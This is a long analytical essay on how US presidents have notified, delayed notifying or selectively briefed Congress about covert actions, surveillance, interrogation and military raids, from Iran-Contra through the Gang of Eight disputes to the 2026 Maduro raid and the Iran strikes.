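At a press conference on November 19, 1986, Reagan claimed the right to delay telling Congress until he thought it proper. The oversight act of 1980 already required presidents who skipped prior notice to inform Congress in a "timely fashion", so his claim depended partly on what Congress and President Carter had understood by that phrase.

Carter at first kept at least two operations in Iran from the committees: the CIA's rescue of six trapped Americans and the failed hostage rescue of April 1980. He planned to brief a few lawmakers about the hostage rescue once it was under way, and CIA Director Stansfield Turner told the committees after it had failed. In both cases a leak could have killed people, and secrecy mattered most while the rescuers were at work.

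Lloyd Cutler, Carter's White House counsel, saw no precedent in this for Reagan. The phrase gave a president "a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months," he said in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway* (1986). In his 1980 testimony, Turner similarly wanted flexibility where lives were in danger or speed was essential, but thought presidents should generally tell Congress about long-running activities at the start.

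Members who wrote the law had also distinguished between withholding prior notice and withholding notice altogether. Senator Walter Huddleston told the Senate that a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice, but could not claim "the identical authority" to withhold timely notice. In the House, Boland said in answer to a question from Hamilton that the president must always give at least timely notice. Neither man specified a number of days. Senator William Proxmire, who cast the only vote against the Senate bill, warned that its reporting rule contained a loophole that would end effective reporting, a warning that seemed justified six years later.

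### The Justice Department's argument

On December 17, 1986, Charles Cooper gave Meese a legal defense of withholding notice from Congress. Cooper headed the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. That opinion, the Justice Department's *The President’s Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), became the main statement of the president's side. Cooper's argument had five steps.

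1. The Constitution gives the president "the executive Power." Abroad, this includes all the discretion that a sovereign normally has, except where the Constitution gives that discretion to another branch. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.
2. Secret diplomacy and intelligence operations lie at the heart of this power. John Jay had argued in *The Federalist* that some people with valuable intelligence would trust the president to keep a secret but would not trust the Senate.
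3. The president may act on his own authority to protect Americans abroad. A federal court accepted this in 1860, after an American warship bombarded a Nicaraguan town where a revolutionary government had attacked US citizens and their property.
4. Congress cannot remove this discretion by statute. Nor can it do so indirectly, by using its oversight powers or by making the president surrender his authority in exchange for money.
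5. Lawyers should read an unclear statute in a way that avoids constitutional doubt. The word "timely" is unclear, so it must leave the president as much choice as the language allows.

From these steps Cooper concluded that notice was due only once the president judged that disclosure would not interfere with the operation's success, and that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over the timing. By the same reasoning, he thought the president could delay notice about money from the CIA's contingency reserve along with notice of the operation.

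Cooper had a reasonable point about secrecy, since a leak could wreck an operation halfway through as well as before it starts, and a hostage may be in as much danger in the third week as on the first day. But his rule lets a president withhold notice longest when an operation runs longest, which is when Congress has the most time to intervene usefully. He also allowed a president to treat linked operations as one undertaking, which could postpone notice until the last one ended.

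The opinion was also hurried. In a footnote, Cooper acknowledged "urgent time pressures" and said he had not tried to analyze all the arguments on both sides. He understood the sales as limited shipments of defensive arms, meant chiefly to open relations with friendlier Iranians. Congressional investigators later described more than 2,000 antitank missiles and a December finding that mentioned only hostages. Someone who accepts Cooper's theory could still doubt that it covered what the administration had done.

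### Congress's reply, and the silence of the courts

The reply begins with Congress's powers to control federal spending, regulate foreign commerce, declare war and make rules for the armed forces, and to pass laws that are necessary and proper for using those powers. Senator Jacob Javits described the 1980 reporting rules as an exercise of that last authority. Members cannot sensibly fund, limit or forbid operations they know nothing about. A duty to inform them also leaves the decision with the president, so it limits him much less than a veto would.

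Cooper's leading case also supported his argument less than he suggested. In *Curtiss-Wright* the president was enforcing an arms embargo that Congress had authorized, so the Court did not have to decide what he could do against Congress's wishes. Cooper conceded in a footnote that Justice Robert Jackson and others had considered the opinion's broad passages unnecessary to the decision. Jackson had also written in 1952, when the Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills, that a president's powers "fluctuate" according to whether he acts with Congress or against it. In 1986 Reagan was acting without giving Congress the notice that a statute required.

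When Cooper defended his position before the Senate committee in December 1987, Cohen asked how members could know that a president was using his exclusive powers properly if nobody told them about it. Cooper had no good answer. Under his theory, the president decides whether a secret falls within his exclusive power, and Congress may learn of that decision only after the operation has ended.

His prepared draft made a different objection. He wrote that Congress makes laws and does not administer them, so it did not need details of nearly every operation within a fixed time and could want them that quickly only to interfere. But members who want to deny further money to a bad operation have a legitimate legislative reason for speed, because learning about it in the first week is much more useful than learning about it in the fourteenth month.

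The president's case is strongest in a short emergency, when telling even a few leaders might endanger lives. A year of silence is much harder to justify on those grounds. American courts have left both questions open. Javits said in 1980 that the courts "have never definitively resolved the matter," a remark quoted in a letter from the White House (1989). Congress and the president each reserved their position when they agreed on the 1980 act, and again after Iran-Contra. Cooper's opinion carried weight inside the executive branch, but it was legal advice to one side of the dispute.

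### The fight over 48 hours, 1987–1991

Two of Reagan's nominees to run the CIA rejected Cooper's reading. Robert Gates, whose 1987 nomination failed over his links to Iran-Contra, told senators that "timely" meant within several days. He hinted that he might resign if a president ordered him to stay silent longer. Webster, the next nominee, agreed with that definition and said a retroactive finding would be illegal.

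House Democrats introduced a bill requiring notice within 48 hours. John Bolton, then at the Justice Department, replied in June 1987 that the bill would unconstitutionally intrude on the president's conduct of foreign relations. In August Reagan offered to make changes by directive instead. Findings would be in writing except in extreme emergencies, none would be retroactive, and notice would come within two working days "in all but the most exceptional circumstances." Cohen called the exception a loophole.

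In September Cohen introduced his own Senate bill requiring notice within 48 hours. McMahon, the CIA official who had discovered the missing finding, supported the deadline in all circumstances. He told senators that the committee had to be a partner in intelligence work, "particularly since it holds the purse strings." But the former national security advisers Henry Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski signed a letter against the House version, as did two former CIA directors, and Webster now saw a serious constitutional question. The Senate passed Cohen's bill by a wide margin in March 1988, but the House held hearings and never acted on its own bill.

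In April 1989 Senator Cohen, a Republican like President Bush, offered the new administration a deal to get reliable notice. He would give up the 48-hour rule if the White House accepted that "timely" meant a few days and withdrew Cooper's opinion. If it refused, he would try to stop the CIA from using its contingency reserve for covert action. The CIA would then have needed the approval of the intelligence and appropriations committees, in addition to the president's, before spending on any new operation.

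The threat was credible. In July the Senate committee voted unanimously for an amendment restricting the reserve. William Barr, Cooper's successor at the Office of Legal Counsel, said the amendment barred use of the reserve whenever the president had withheld prior notice, and he called this an unconstitutional condition on the president's powers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney urged the administration to threaten a veto.

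President Bush's lawyers had a practical reason to resist a fixed deadline for notifying Congress. Although the reporting law contained no penalty, two of them warned that if it set a 48-hour limit and Bush ever exceeded it, prosecutors might indict him and his advisers for conspiring to violate it. As late as 1991, Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser and a former member of the Tower commission, raised a similar worry about the law on independent counsels, the special prosecutors who investigated senior officials.

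The two sides settled on a letter, which Bush sent on October 30, 1989, to David Boren, the chairman of the Senate committee. He sent Cohen a similar text. Bush wrote that he expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and to report within a few days in the rare exceptions. He would base any longer delay on his constitutional authority. Cohen now had a clear statement of Bush's intentions, but no promise that he would always follow them. Bush also quoted Cooper's phrase about "virtually unfettered discretion" and did not withdraw the opinion.

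The truce broke down in 1990, when House and Senate negotiators wrote an explanation of that year's intelligence bill that defined "timely" as within a few days, with no exception for the president's constitutional claims. Bush let the bill die unsigned on November 30, a pocket veto. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi connect the veto with Cheney's advice about the contingency reserve, but Bush gave other reasons. In his *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990), he objected mainly to a clause that treated an American "request" to a foreign government or private citizen as a covert action by itself. He feared that diplomats would have to report sensitive conversations to Congress before holding them. His second objection was to the explanation of "timely".

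After months of closed negotiations, Congress dropped the "request" clause and kept the timely-notice rule unchanged in substance. In his *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), Bush welcomed both decisions and repeated that he would follow the interpretation of timely notice in his 1989 letters. He also claimed constitutional authority to withhold information that could significantly harm foreign relations or national security.

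### What the 1991 act closed

The new law dealt well with the failures of late 1985. Its rules on written and retroactive findings would have barred both the unwritten approval of the first sale and the December finding that retroactively approved the November flight. The rules also cover the NSC staff, as the Los Angeles Times noted at the time. Reagan had adopted some of these reforms by directive in 1987, but a later president could have revoked that directive.

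The act did less about third parties. Its disclosure rule would have covered the Enterprise, but the rule helps Congress only after it receives the finding. Because the "request" clause is gone, a president who merely encourages another government to act can argue that the United States is not conducting a covert action. The Reagan administration could have made that argument about Saudi Arabia's secret donations to the Contras and about Israel's first two shipments in 1985, though the NSC staff was closely involved in the shipments.

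The 1991 act did not settle how long a president may delay notice. Suppose a president today signed a finding like the one of January 17, 1986. It would be in writing and signed before the shipments, and the president could add whatever the act requires about agencies and outside parties. The president could then skip prior notice, and the only limit on the delay would be the word "timely". Bush's letter suggests telling the committees within a few days, but it does not bind his successors. On Cooper's reading, another delay of nine and a half months could be lawful.

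## Surveillance and interrogation after 2001: notice to a few members

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush started two secret programs against al Qaeda. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, monitored some international calls and e-mails of people in the United States without court orders. The CIA held suspects in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them with harsh techniques, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Unlike Reagan in the Iran arms sales, Bush had officials tell someone in Congress about each program within two months. But for years they told only a few members, who could not share what they heard.

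| | Surveillance | Interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 4, 2001 | August 2002, when the CIA first used the harsh techniques |
| First briefings | October 25, 2001, for the two leaders of each intelligence committee | September 4, 2002, for the House committee's leaders; September 27 for the Senate's |
| Public disclosure | December 15, 2005, by the New York Times | September 6, 2006, by the president, after earlier leaks |
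| Access for the whole Senate committee | May 2006 | September 6, 2006 |
| Time from start to full access | About four years and seven months | About four years and one month |

### Rockefeller's letter

Bush allowed the NSA to intercept calls and e-mails when it believed they began or ended abroad and involved someone linked to al Qaeda. It could also collect records of phone calls and e-mails in bulk, including numbers, addresses and times. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required an order from a special court for wiretaps inside the United States, but the administration did not ask for one.

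When NSA director Michael Hayden testified in public before the House and Senate intelligence committees on October 17, 2002, most of their members did not know that his agency had been wiretapping without warrants for a year. Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee*, put the number of uninformed members at 13 of 15 in the Senate and 18 of 20 in the House. The committees were jointly investigating the September 11 attacks, and Hayden urged them to find out where their constituents wanted to draw the line between security and liberty.

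John D. Rockefeller IV, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003 and joined the small group receiving briefings. After a briefing on July 17, he consulted the committee's Democratic staff director, without revealing what he had heard, and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney. He wrote by hand because, according to the journalist James Risen, administration officials had told him to write the letter himself.

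In a letter that Cheney never answered, Rockefeller wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel on his own, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." The briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large databases for signs of terrorism. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran arms sales, had led it. Congress knew about that project and cut off most of its funding later in 2003. Rockefeller had no comparable way to act on the NSA program, so he kept a copy of his letter in a sealed envelope.

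When the program became public in December 2005, the administration stressed that it had briefed Congress a dozen times. In NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*, Rockefeller rejected what he saw as the implication that he had consented, calling it "totally phony." He released the letter on December 19, after Hayden confirmed that it contained nothing classified. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, was "puzzled" by Rockefeller's claim that he had been unable to act on his concerns. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’* reported that Cheney later dismissed the letter as "a bit of a CYA letter," meaning that Rockefeller had written it to protect himself.

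Rockefeller's failure to demand an end to the program is poor evidence that he approved of it, because the administration had asked him to judge a technical and legal matter without technical or legal help. Still, the critics have a point, because his letter raised doubts but did not ask Cheney to stop the program. Hayden later recalled that no member suggested stopping it at any of the briefings, 17 of which took place before the press reports.

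Even the date of his first briefing is uncertain. His staff told UPI (2005) that it was the July meeting, but Adler and colleagues, who include former members of his staff, describe an earlier briefing in January. Members could not easily settle such questions from their own records. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to Bush in January 2006 that those who received limited briefings "cannot take notes."

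### The lawyers who refused

Bush renewed the surveillance program about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified each renewal as lawful. Until 2003 a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions supporting it. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not discuss a FISA provision that allowed warrantless surveillance for 15 days after Congress declared war, which suggested that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out the 1952 steel mills decision, the leading case on presidents who act against Congress's wishes.

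His successors noticed these gaps soon after they gained access to the program. They also found that he had described some of its activities inaccurately. In March 2004 James Comey, who was acting as attorney general while John Ashcroft was in the hospital, refused to certify part of the program, apparently the bulk collection of e-mail records.

On March 10, the day before the authorization expired, Cheney and other officials called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting at the White House. It was the first briefing on the program to include the top party leaders of both chambers. One of them, House minority leader Nancy Pelosi, had known about the program since October 2001, when she was the senior Democrat on the House committee. Nobody from the Justice Department attended. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, said the leaders had agreed the program should continue, but Rockefeller,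 Pelosi and the Senate minority leader, Tom Daschle, later denied this. The government has never released an official record of what the leaders said.

The meeting gave the members no power to stop the program, and Hayden decided the next day to keep it running. According to a leaked draft by the NSA's inspector general, which Adler and colleagues cite, one of his reasons was that the members he had briefed supported it.

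Bush renewed the program on March 11 without the Justice Department's certification. Comey and FBI director Robert Mueller prepared to resign, and within about a week Bush agreed to end the disputed activities. In July the FISA court approved a new program for collecting e-mail records.

No law required the attorney general's certification, which came from inside the executive branch, and Bush went ahead without it for several days. But the Justice Department lawyers could study the program in detail, and their resignations would have embarrassed the president. They got the program changed in a few weeks, after more than two years of briefings to members of Congress had produced no visible change.

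### Why limited notice was legally doubtful

The Gang of Eight exception is part of the covert action law, which does not cover intelligence collection. For collection, a separate provision requires agencies to keep the full committees informed, subject to the protection of sensitive sources and methods.

At their confirmation hearings in 2009, two of President Obama's nominees rejected the way the Bush administration had briefed Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, Leon Panetta, the nominee for CIA director, testified that the NSA program was not a covert action, so notice should not have been limited to the Gang of Eight. Dennis Blair, the nominee for director of national intelligence, put the CIA's interrogations in the same category as the NSA program, sensitive collection.

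Hayden disagreed about the interrogations. He thought they had begun as a covert action, and Bush had signed covert action authorities for detaining suspects on September 17, 2001. If Hayden was right, the statute allowed limited notice in principle, but the first briefings did not follow its form. They went to four committee leaders, a group that neither the statute nor the committees' rules mention, and came after the CIA had begun using the techniques. The administration would have had to argue that harsh interrogation was not a significant new undertaking under the 2001 authorities.

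The executive defended limited notice by citing secrecy and the president's constitutional powers. In his surveillance orders, Bush said he would inform members of Congress once he judged that national defense allowed it. Charles Cooper had made a similar argument for Reagan in 1986. Defenders of limited notice added that the few members who knew could still complain to the president or try to withhold money.

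A leak could have led al Qaeda to change how it communicated, but that danger would last as long as the program did, so the argument would justify never informing the full committees. Congress had designed the exception for rare and extraordinary cases. The administration's position also troubled some Republicans. Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, told Cheney in a June 2006 letter that it "denigrates the constitutional authority and responsibility of the Congress" (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2006).

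The committees gained access slowly, even after the program was public. In March 2006 the Senate committee and the administration agreed that a seven-member subcommittee would oversee the program. All committee members got access in May, but only three staff members did, not including the Democrats' lawyer. Rockefeller had requested the presidential orders and legal opinions behind the program in February, but by September he had received only a fax of approved talking points.

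The administration finally produced the orders and opinions on October 9, 2007. By then it wanted Congress to rewrite FISA and to protect telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with the program. The committee took up a bill nine days later and approved it by 13 votes to 2. Members got what they wanted when the president needed something from them, as senators had in 1983 when they obtained a new finding on Nicaragua.

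### What the CIA told Congress about interrogation

The CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, its first detainee under the 2001 authorities, on March 28, 2002. The Senate committee asked about his interrogation, but the agency did not reveal that officials were considering harsher techniques. The Justice Department approved those techniques on August 1, and the CIA then began to use them. It briefed the House committee's leaders about five weeks later and the Senate committee's leaders after eight weeks.

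People at the House briefing questioned whether the techniques would be legal if other countries used them. The CIA deleted this detail from its one-paragraph record of the meeting, then copied the altered paragraph almost word for word as its record of the Senate briefing. Bob Graham, the Senate committee's chairman, asked several times for more information. In internal e-mails, CIA officials discussed how to get "off the hook on the cheap." The CIA had not answered Graham by the time he left the committee.

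It is harder to establish what Rockefeller knew in 2003. He missed a briefing that February, though a list the CIA compiled in 2009 mentions a later briefing for him alone. Another CIA document records that he attended a briefing in September 2003, but Adler and colleagues found evidence only that officials had prepared for it. Adler and colleagues had worked for Rockefeller and had reason to present him favorably, while the CIA had reason to show that it had informed him early. The CIA's list also contains at least one error about who attended a briefing.

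Rockefeller did attend a briefing in July 2004. Notes from it suggest that he and Roberts generally supported the CIA's interrogations but questioned whether the techniques worked. He grew more skeptical after the committee's review of the faulty prewar intelligence on Iraq. In March 2005 he asked CIA officials whether the agency had videotaped any interrogations. Jose Rodriguez, who ran its counterterrorism center, did not reveal that tapes existed, and later that year he ordered their destruction.

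The CIA's list suggests that Roberts and the Democrats' staff director learned of the tapes in February 2003. If the list is correct, someone on Rockefeller's own side of the committee knew the answer two years before he asked the question. The staff director had left that job by the time he asked.

Three days after that briefing, all seven Democrats on the Senate committee asked for an investigation. Cheney opposed it, and the Republican majority refused. Rockefeller said, in a statement quoted in emptywheel's *Rockefeller to Politico Read the Damn SSCI Narrative Already* (2009), that not all members of either intelligence committee were fully briefed until the day Bush disclosed the program in September 2006.

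### The 2014 Senate report and the CIA's reply

The Senate Intelligence Committee began a full study in March 2009, after an inquiry into the destroyed tapes, and approved the finished study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. Two years later, it released an executive summary and findings but kept the full study, more than 6,700 pages long, classified (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2014). The committee concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate accounts of how harsh the interrogations were and how well they worked, and that the agency had actively avoided or impeded congressional oversight.

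Some of the inaccurate testimony came after the whole committee had gained access. The committee compared the April 2007 testimony of Hayden, by then CIA director, with the agency's own records and listed many discrepancies. More members had heard the account, but they still depended on the CIA for the facts. Mark Udall, a Democrat on the committee, complained that the CIA had also misled the White House.

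Investigators worked mainly from documents, which Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said arrived in a "document dump." The Republican members had withdrawn in 2009, after the attorney general opened a criminal investigation, because they expected many witnesses to refuse interviews. Their concern was fair, since interviews might have explained why officials made particular statements.

Time reported that current and former intelligence officials, and Republicans in Congress, argued that the program had produced much of the information used against al Qaeda's leaders. The CIA published a reply disputing many of the findings. The agency admitted that some of its statements had been inaccurate but denied systematically and intentionally misleading Congress. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how common the errors were and whether officials had made them on purpose, but a member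 relying on a false briefing in 2003 would have been misinformed in either case.

### Panetta's disclosure and the reforms of 2010

In May 2009 Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, accused the CIA of misleading her about waterboarding at the September 2002 briefing. The agency's list of briefings suggested that it had told her which techniques it had already used. Panetta, now the CIA's director, would not vouch for the accuracy of its records.

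The next month Panetta discovered a counterterrorism program that the CIA had kept from the committees since 2001. He canceled it and told both committees the following day, June 24. According to press reports, the CIA had planned to send small teams to kill or capture al Qaeda leaders but had never carried out a mission. Reporters also wrote that Cheney had ordered the agency not to inform Congress. Some former officials replied that the plan had never advanced far enough to require notice. If so, agency officials had made that judgment for almost eight years without Congress's knowledge.

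The House committee's bill would have taken the decision to limit notice away from the president. It would have replaced the Gang of Eight procedure with a duty to brief all members of both intelligence committees, unless a committee decided under its own written rules that fewer members needed access. A member who objected to an operation could have sent the objection to the director of national intelligence, who would have had 48 hours to pass it to the president.

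Republicans on the committee objected that the bill had no way to resolve disputes between the president and a committee, and did not require the two parties to agree on who should have access. The committee rejected an alternative under which its chairman and senior minority member would have decided together. If those two disagreed, the president's request for secrecy would have prevailed.

On July 8, 2009, the Obama administration warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto over the House proposal, which it said would restrict an established way for presidents to protect their most sensitive operations. The House bill would not have let Congress block an operation, but the White House wanted to keep control over who was told about one.

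The Senate committee kept the Gang of Eight but proposed tighter reporting rules, and Blair said he would recommend a veto of those too. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House eventually accepted the Senate's approach. Obama signed the changes into law in October 2010. Each of the main changes addressed a problem from the Bush years.

| Problem after 2001 | Requirement added in 2010 | What remained open |
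|---|---|---|
| Most committee members did not know that a program existed | Give them a general description when details go only to a smaller group | The president decides how much the description reveals |
| Members could not examine the legal arguments | Disclose the legal basis | The law does not expressly require dissenting legal views, which the House bill did |
| Nobody had to explain in writing why access was limited | Give written reasons | No outside body reviews those reasons |
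| Members and agencies disagreed about who knew what | Record which members received notice, and when | The record need not include what officials told them |
| Limited access lasted for more than four years | Review it every 180 days | The president can keep renewing it |

The duty to disclose the legal basis also applies to intelligence collection, but the other changes apply only to covert action. In 2009, the Congressional Research Service had described the option of stating explicitly that limited notice is only for covert action, but Congress did not adopt it. A president who wanted to brief only four members about another surveillance program would face the same legal objections as Bush, with few new safeguards designed for that situation.

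### What members need to use notice

The 2010 law would have helped Rockefeller most by giving him a right to ask for the legal reasoning behind the surveillance program, but he would still have needed expert help to assess it. Yoo's successors spotted serious gaps because they knew the law and could study the documents. A committee lawyer might have done the same in 2001, but the statute gives recipients of limited notice no right to bring staff or outside experts. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2009 that Gang of Eight members often received their briefings one at a time, sometimes by secure telephone. It suggested letting them take notes and consult one another more formally.

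Members also need accurate facts, which they can rarely check. Adler and colleagues write that the slides prepared for the September 2003 briefing on interrogation contained false information about how humane and effective the program was. Officials had prepared similar material for Secretary of State Colin Powell and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who also had not heard about the program before. If cabinet members could not easily spot the errors, a senator without expert help was unlikely to.

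Correct information can also arrive too late. In October 2004 the Senate passed a measure that would have applied the ban on torture and cruel treatment to all US officials, including intelligence officers. House and Senate negotiators removed it after the White House objected, and two of them said the question was too complex to settle in that bill. When Democrats on the Senate committee asked for an investigation in March 2005, the CIA had already finished interrogating most of the 39 prisoners on whom it used the harsh techniques.

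Even a member with accurate information may not be allowed to share it with colleagues. In 2005 Carl Levin, another Democrat on the Senate committee, repeatedly asked for a secret Justice Department opinion that approved specific techniques. He did not know that Roberts and Rockefeller had received it in June 2004, attached to an inspector general's report, under rules that barred them from showing it to other members. That July Levin stood in for Rockefeller at a hearing and read out a statement in which Rockefeller demanded the administration's secret legal opinions for the whole committee.

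Telling the full committee about a program solves only part of this problem. In October 2008 Rockefeller and Senator Ron Wyden, who both had access to secret FISA court decisions, asked the government to publish the important ones, but they could not name an example in public. One decision they had in mind had approved the bulk collection of e-mail records. The government declassified it only after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked NSA documents in 2013.

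## Venezuela and Iran, 2025–2026: late and selective notice

In October 2025, after press reports, President Trump confirmed that he had authorized CIA covert action in Venezuela. Less than three months later, American troops captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that Congress heard about only after it had begun. The United States also bombed Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026. The administration told a different set of congressional leaders before each of the Iran operations.

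### A covert action the president confirmed

Trump disclosed little about what he had authorized. Just Security could only list possibilities, including raids on Venezuelan officials, cyberattacks, propaganda, and payments meant to provoke a military coup. The administration's public reason was drug trafficking. Just Security found this unconvincing because little of the cocaine and almost none of the fentanyl reaching the United States passes through Venezuela. Before the January raid, a drone strike destroyed a Venezuelan port facility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Press reports linked the strike to the CIA. If they were right, the strike probably relied on the finding, but its text is secret.

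The public does not know when Trump reported the finding, or whether he reported it to the full intelligence committees or only to the Gang of Eight. At least some members felt poorly informed. A letter from Senator Bennet's office, *Final Venezuela Congressional Hearing Letter* (2026), argued that officials "may have failed" in their duty to keep Congress informed about planning for regime change, but it did not specify which agencies.

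Trump confirmed that he had authorized covert action, but he did not acknowledge any particular operation. A secret payment to a Venezuelan general, for example, would still meet the legal definition of covert action if the government meant to hide its role, so the rules on findings and notice would still apply.

If a president plans from the start to acknowledge an operation, it falls outside the definition of covert action and needs no finding, even if the CIA runs it. The intelligence committees would have to rely on the agencies' general duty to keep them informed about significant intelligence activities. A president can therefore reduce the formal requirements by being open about an operation.

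Public confirmation also helps members of Congress. Senator Rockefeller could not discuss the NSA's surveillance program in 2003 because its existence was secret, but after October 2025 any member could publicly debate whether the CIA should operate in Venezuela. Just Security suggested that Republicans might put some pressure on Trump, since they were already complaining about the lack of information on US strikes against alleged drug boats. It also suggested that Democratic opposition could help the officials who wanted to negotiate with Maduro. Neither party had stopped the military campaign by January 2026.

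### The raid and the reasons for silence

On January 3, 2026, US forces struck targets across Venezuela, seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. The CIA played an important supporting role, and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, later credited the agency's cyber intelligence officers with helping troops find and seize Maduro within minutes of landing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says*).

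The Gang of Eight received no briefing before the strikes began, according to several sources quoted in ABC News' *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*. One source said the Defense Department notified congressional staff after the operation started. Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed the same day that members had not known in advance. Republican leaders also said they received no warning, according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), so the administration had not simply favored its own party.

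Rubio and Trump defended the silence at a news conference that day. TheWrap's *Trump Shares Maduro Capture Photos* quotes Trump saying that "Congress has a tendency to leak." A leak could have killed American troops or let Maduro escape, but Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure for covert action to deal with that danger, and Trump could have notified the same small group here. He had indicated weeks earlier that he would not brief lawmakers before any land operation in Venezuela, so he did not make the choice under pressure on the final night.

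Critics in Congress questioned how closely the administration had guarded its plans. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Trump that, by Trump's own account, oil executives had heard about the plans before members of Congress did. If that account was accurate, Trump had trusted private businesspeople with something he would not tell the eight leaders, although the executives may have known very little.

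Rubio gave a more practical reason. He called the raid a "trigger-based mission" that could go ahead only under certain conditions, which officials had watched for night after night. He said they could hardly call members to tell them that something might happen in the next 15 days. This is a good argument against announcing a date, but notice can be useful without one. Under the covert action statute, a president reports a finding after approving it, even if the operation might not start for weeks, or at all. Rubio could have told the eight leaders that Trump had approved a raid and was waiting for the right conditions. They would then have had time to ask about its legal basis and what would happen in Venezuela afterward.

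The administration's supporters also argued that the raid was an arrest. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Fox News that Congress did not need notice every time the executive branch arrested someone. Another Republican senator, Mike Lee, at first asked what could justify the raid without a vote in Congress. He dropped the objection after Rubio told him by phone that the strikes had protected the people carrying out the arrest warrant.

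The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had supplied a legal opinion along these lines. According to Pompilio's summary in Lawfare, the office claimed that the operation was not war in the constitutional sense and that the president has inherent power to order arrests abroad. It reasoned that law enforcement officers needed military protection because they expected armed resistance. It acknowledged significant risks but judged an all-out war unlikely.

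Just Security criticized the opinion, pointing out that the office wrote only that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation fell short of war, which is weaker than concluding that it did. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* argued that an attack on another state, clearly aimed at removing its leader, needed authorization from Congress even under the office's own generous test. A supporter of limiting Trump's powers called the law enforcement label "absurd" in the Senate debate of January 8 (Congressional Record, 2026).

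The warrant was real and explains why Maduro ended up in a New York court, but it explains much less about the bombing or Trump's statement that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition. Two days after the raid, the administration also sent Congress a war powers report, which presidents do not do for ordinary arrests. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's catalogue entry, *Report 20260105A* (2026), records that the administration's report described or implied both hostilities and the entry of troops equipped for combat.

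### How the label decided who had to hear

The raid was secret until it happened, but it was not a covert action. In an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Jacobson (2026) quotes the law professor Michael Glennon, who said the raid "simply cannot fit" the definition. Almost every military operation has confidential parts, but the government did not mean to hide its role in this one, and Trump announced the capture on social media within hours.

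Whether the rules on findings and prior notice apply to a raid depends on how officials classify it beforehand. Troops also carried out the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, and President Obama announced it the same night, but his administration ran it as a covert action, so the rules applied. An administration that plans a similar raid as an acknowledged military operation avoids them altogether.

| How officials classify the operation | Who in Congress must hear | When |
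|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it begins |
| Military action involving hostilities | "Congress" in consultation, then the leaders of each chamber by written report | Before it begins where possible, then within 48 hours |
| Intelligence gathering in support of troops | The intelligence committees, if the activity is significant | As part of keeping them currently informed |
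| An ordinary arrest | Nobody, under these laws | No deadline |

The main law for the Maduro raid was the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must also report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them in.

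Consulting people ordinarily means asking for their advice while the decision is still open, so a duty to consult is stronger than a duty to give notice. It is also vaguer, because the resolution doesn't say which members the president must consult, how long beforehand, or who decides whether consultation was possible. Jacobson concluded that the administration might have violated this duty in January, and noted that courts have given little guidance on how Congress and the president share war powers. The reporting duty has a fixed deadline, unlike the "timely fashion" rule for covert action, but a president can fully comply with it after a raid is over.

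The resolution also requires the president to end the use of force if Congress does not approve it within 60 days, with up to 30 more days in an emergency. On paper, this gives Congress a second check on long wars, but it comes too late to affect a raid that lasts a few hours.

### Iran in June 2025 and February 2026

Trump first attacked Iran in June 2025, when he ordered strikes on three nuclear sites. Jacobson reports that the administration told Republicans, but not Democrats, about the coming strikes. Public accounts conflict about exactly when individual leaders received calls. ABC News' *Senate rejects effort to restrain Trump on Iran* reports that Trump bombed the sites over a weekend, sent the required letter on Monday, and gave Congress its first briefings on Thursday.

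Telling only one party would have defeated the purpose of the Gang of Eight, which normally includes four leaders from each party, because it would have left out the opposition leaders, who are the most likely to object. But the group's legal role comes from the covert action statute, and the strikes were an open military attack. The War Powers Resolution does not specify which members must be consulted, so an administration could argue that talking to a few Republicans counted as consulting Congress.

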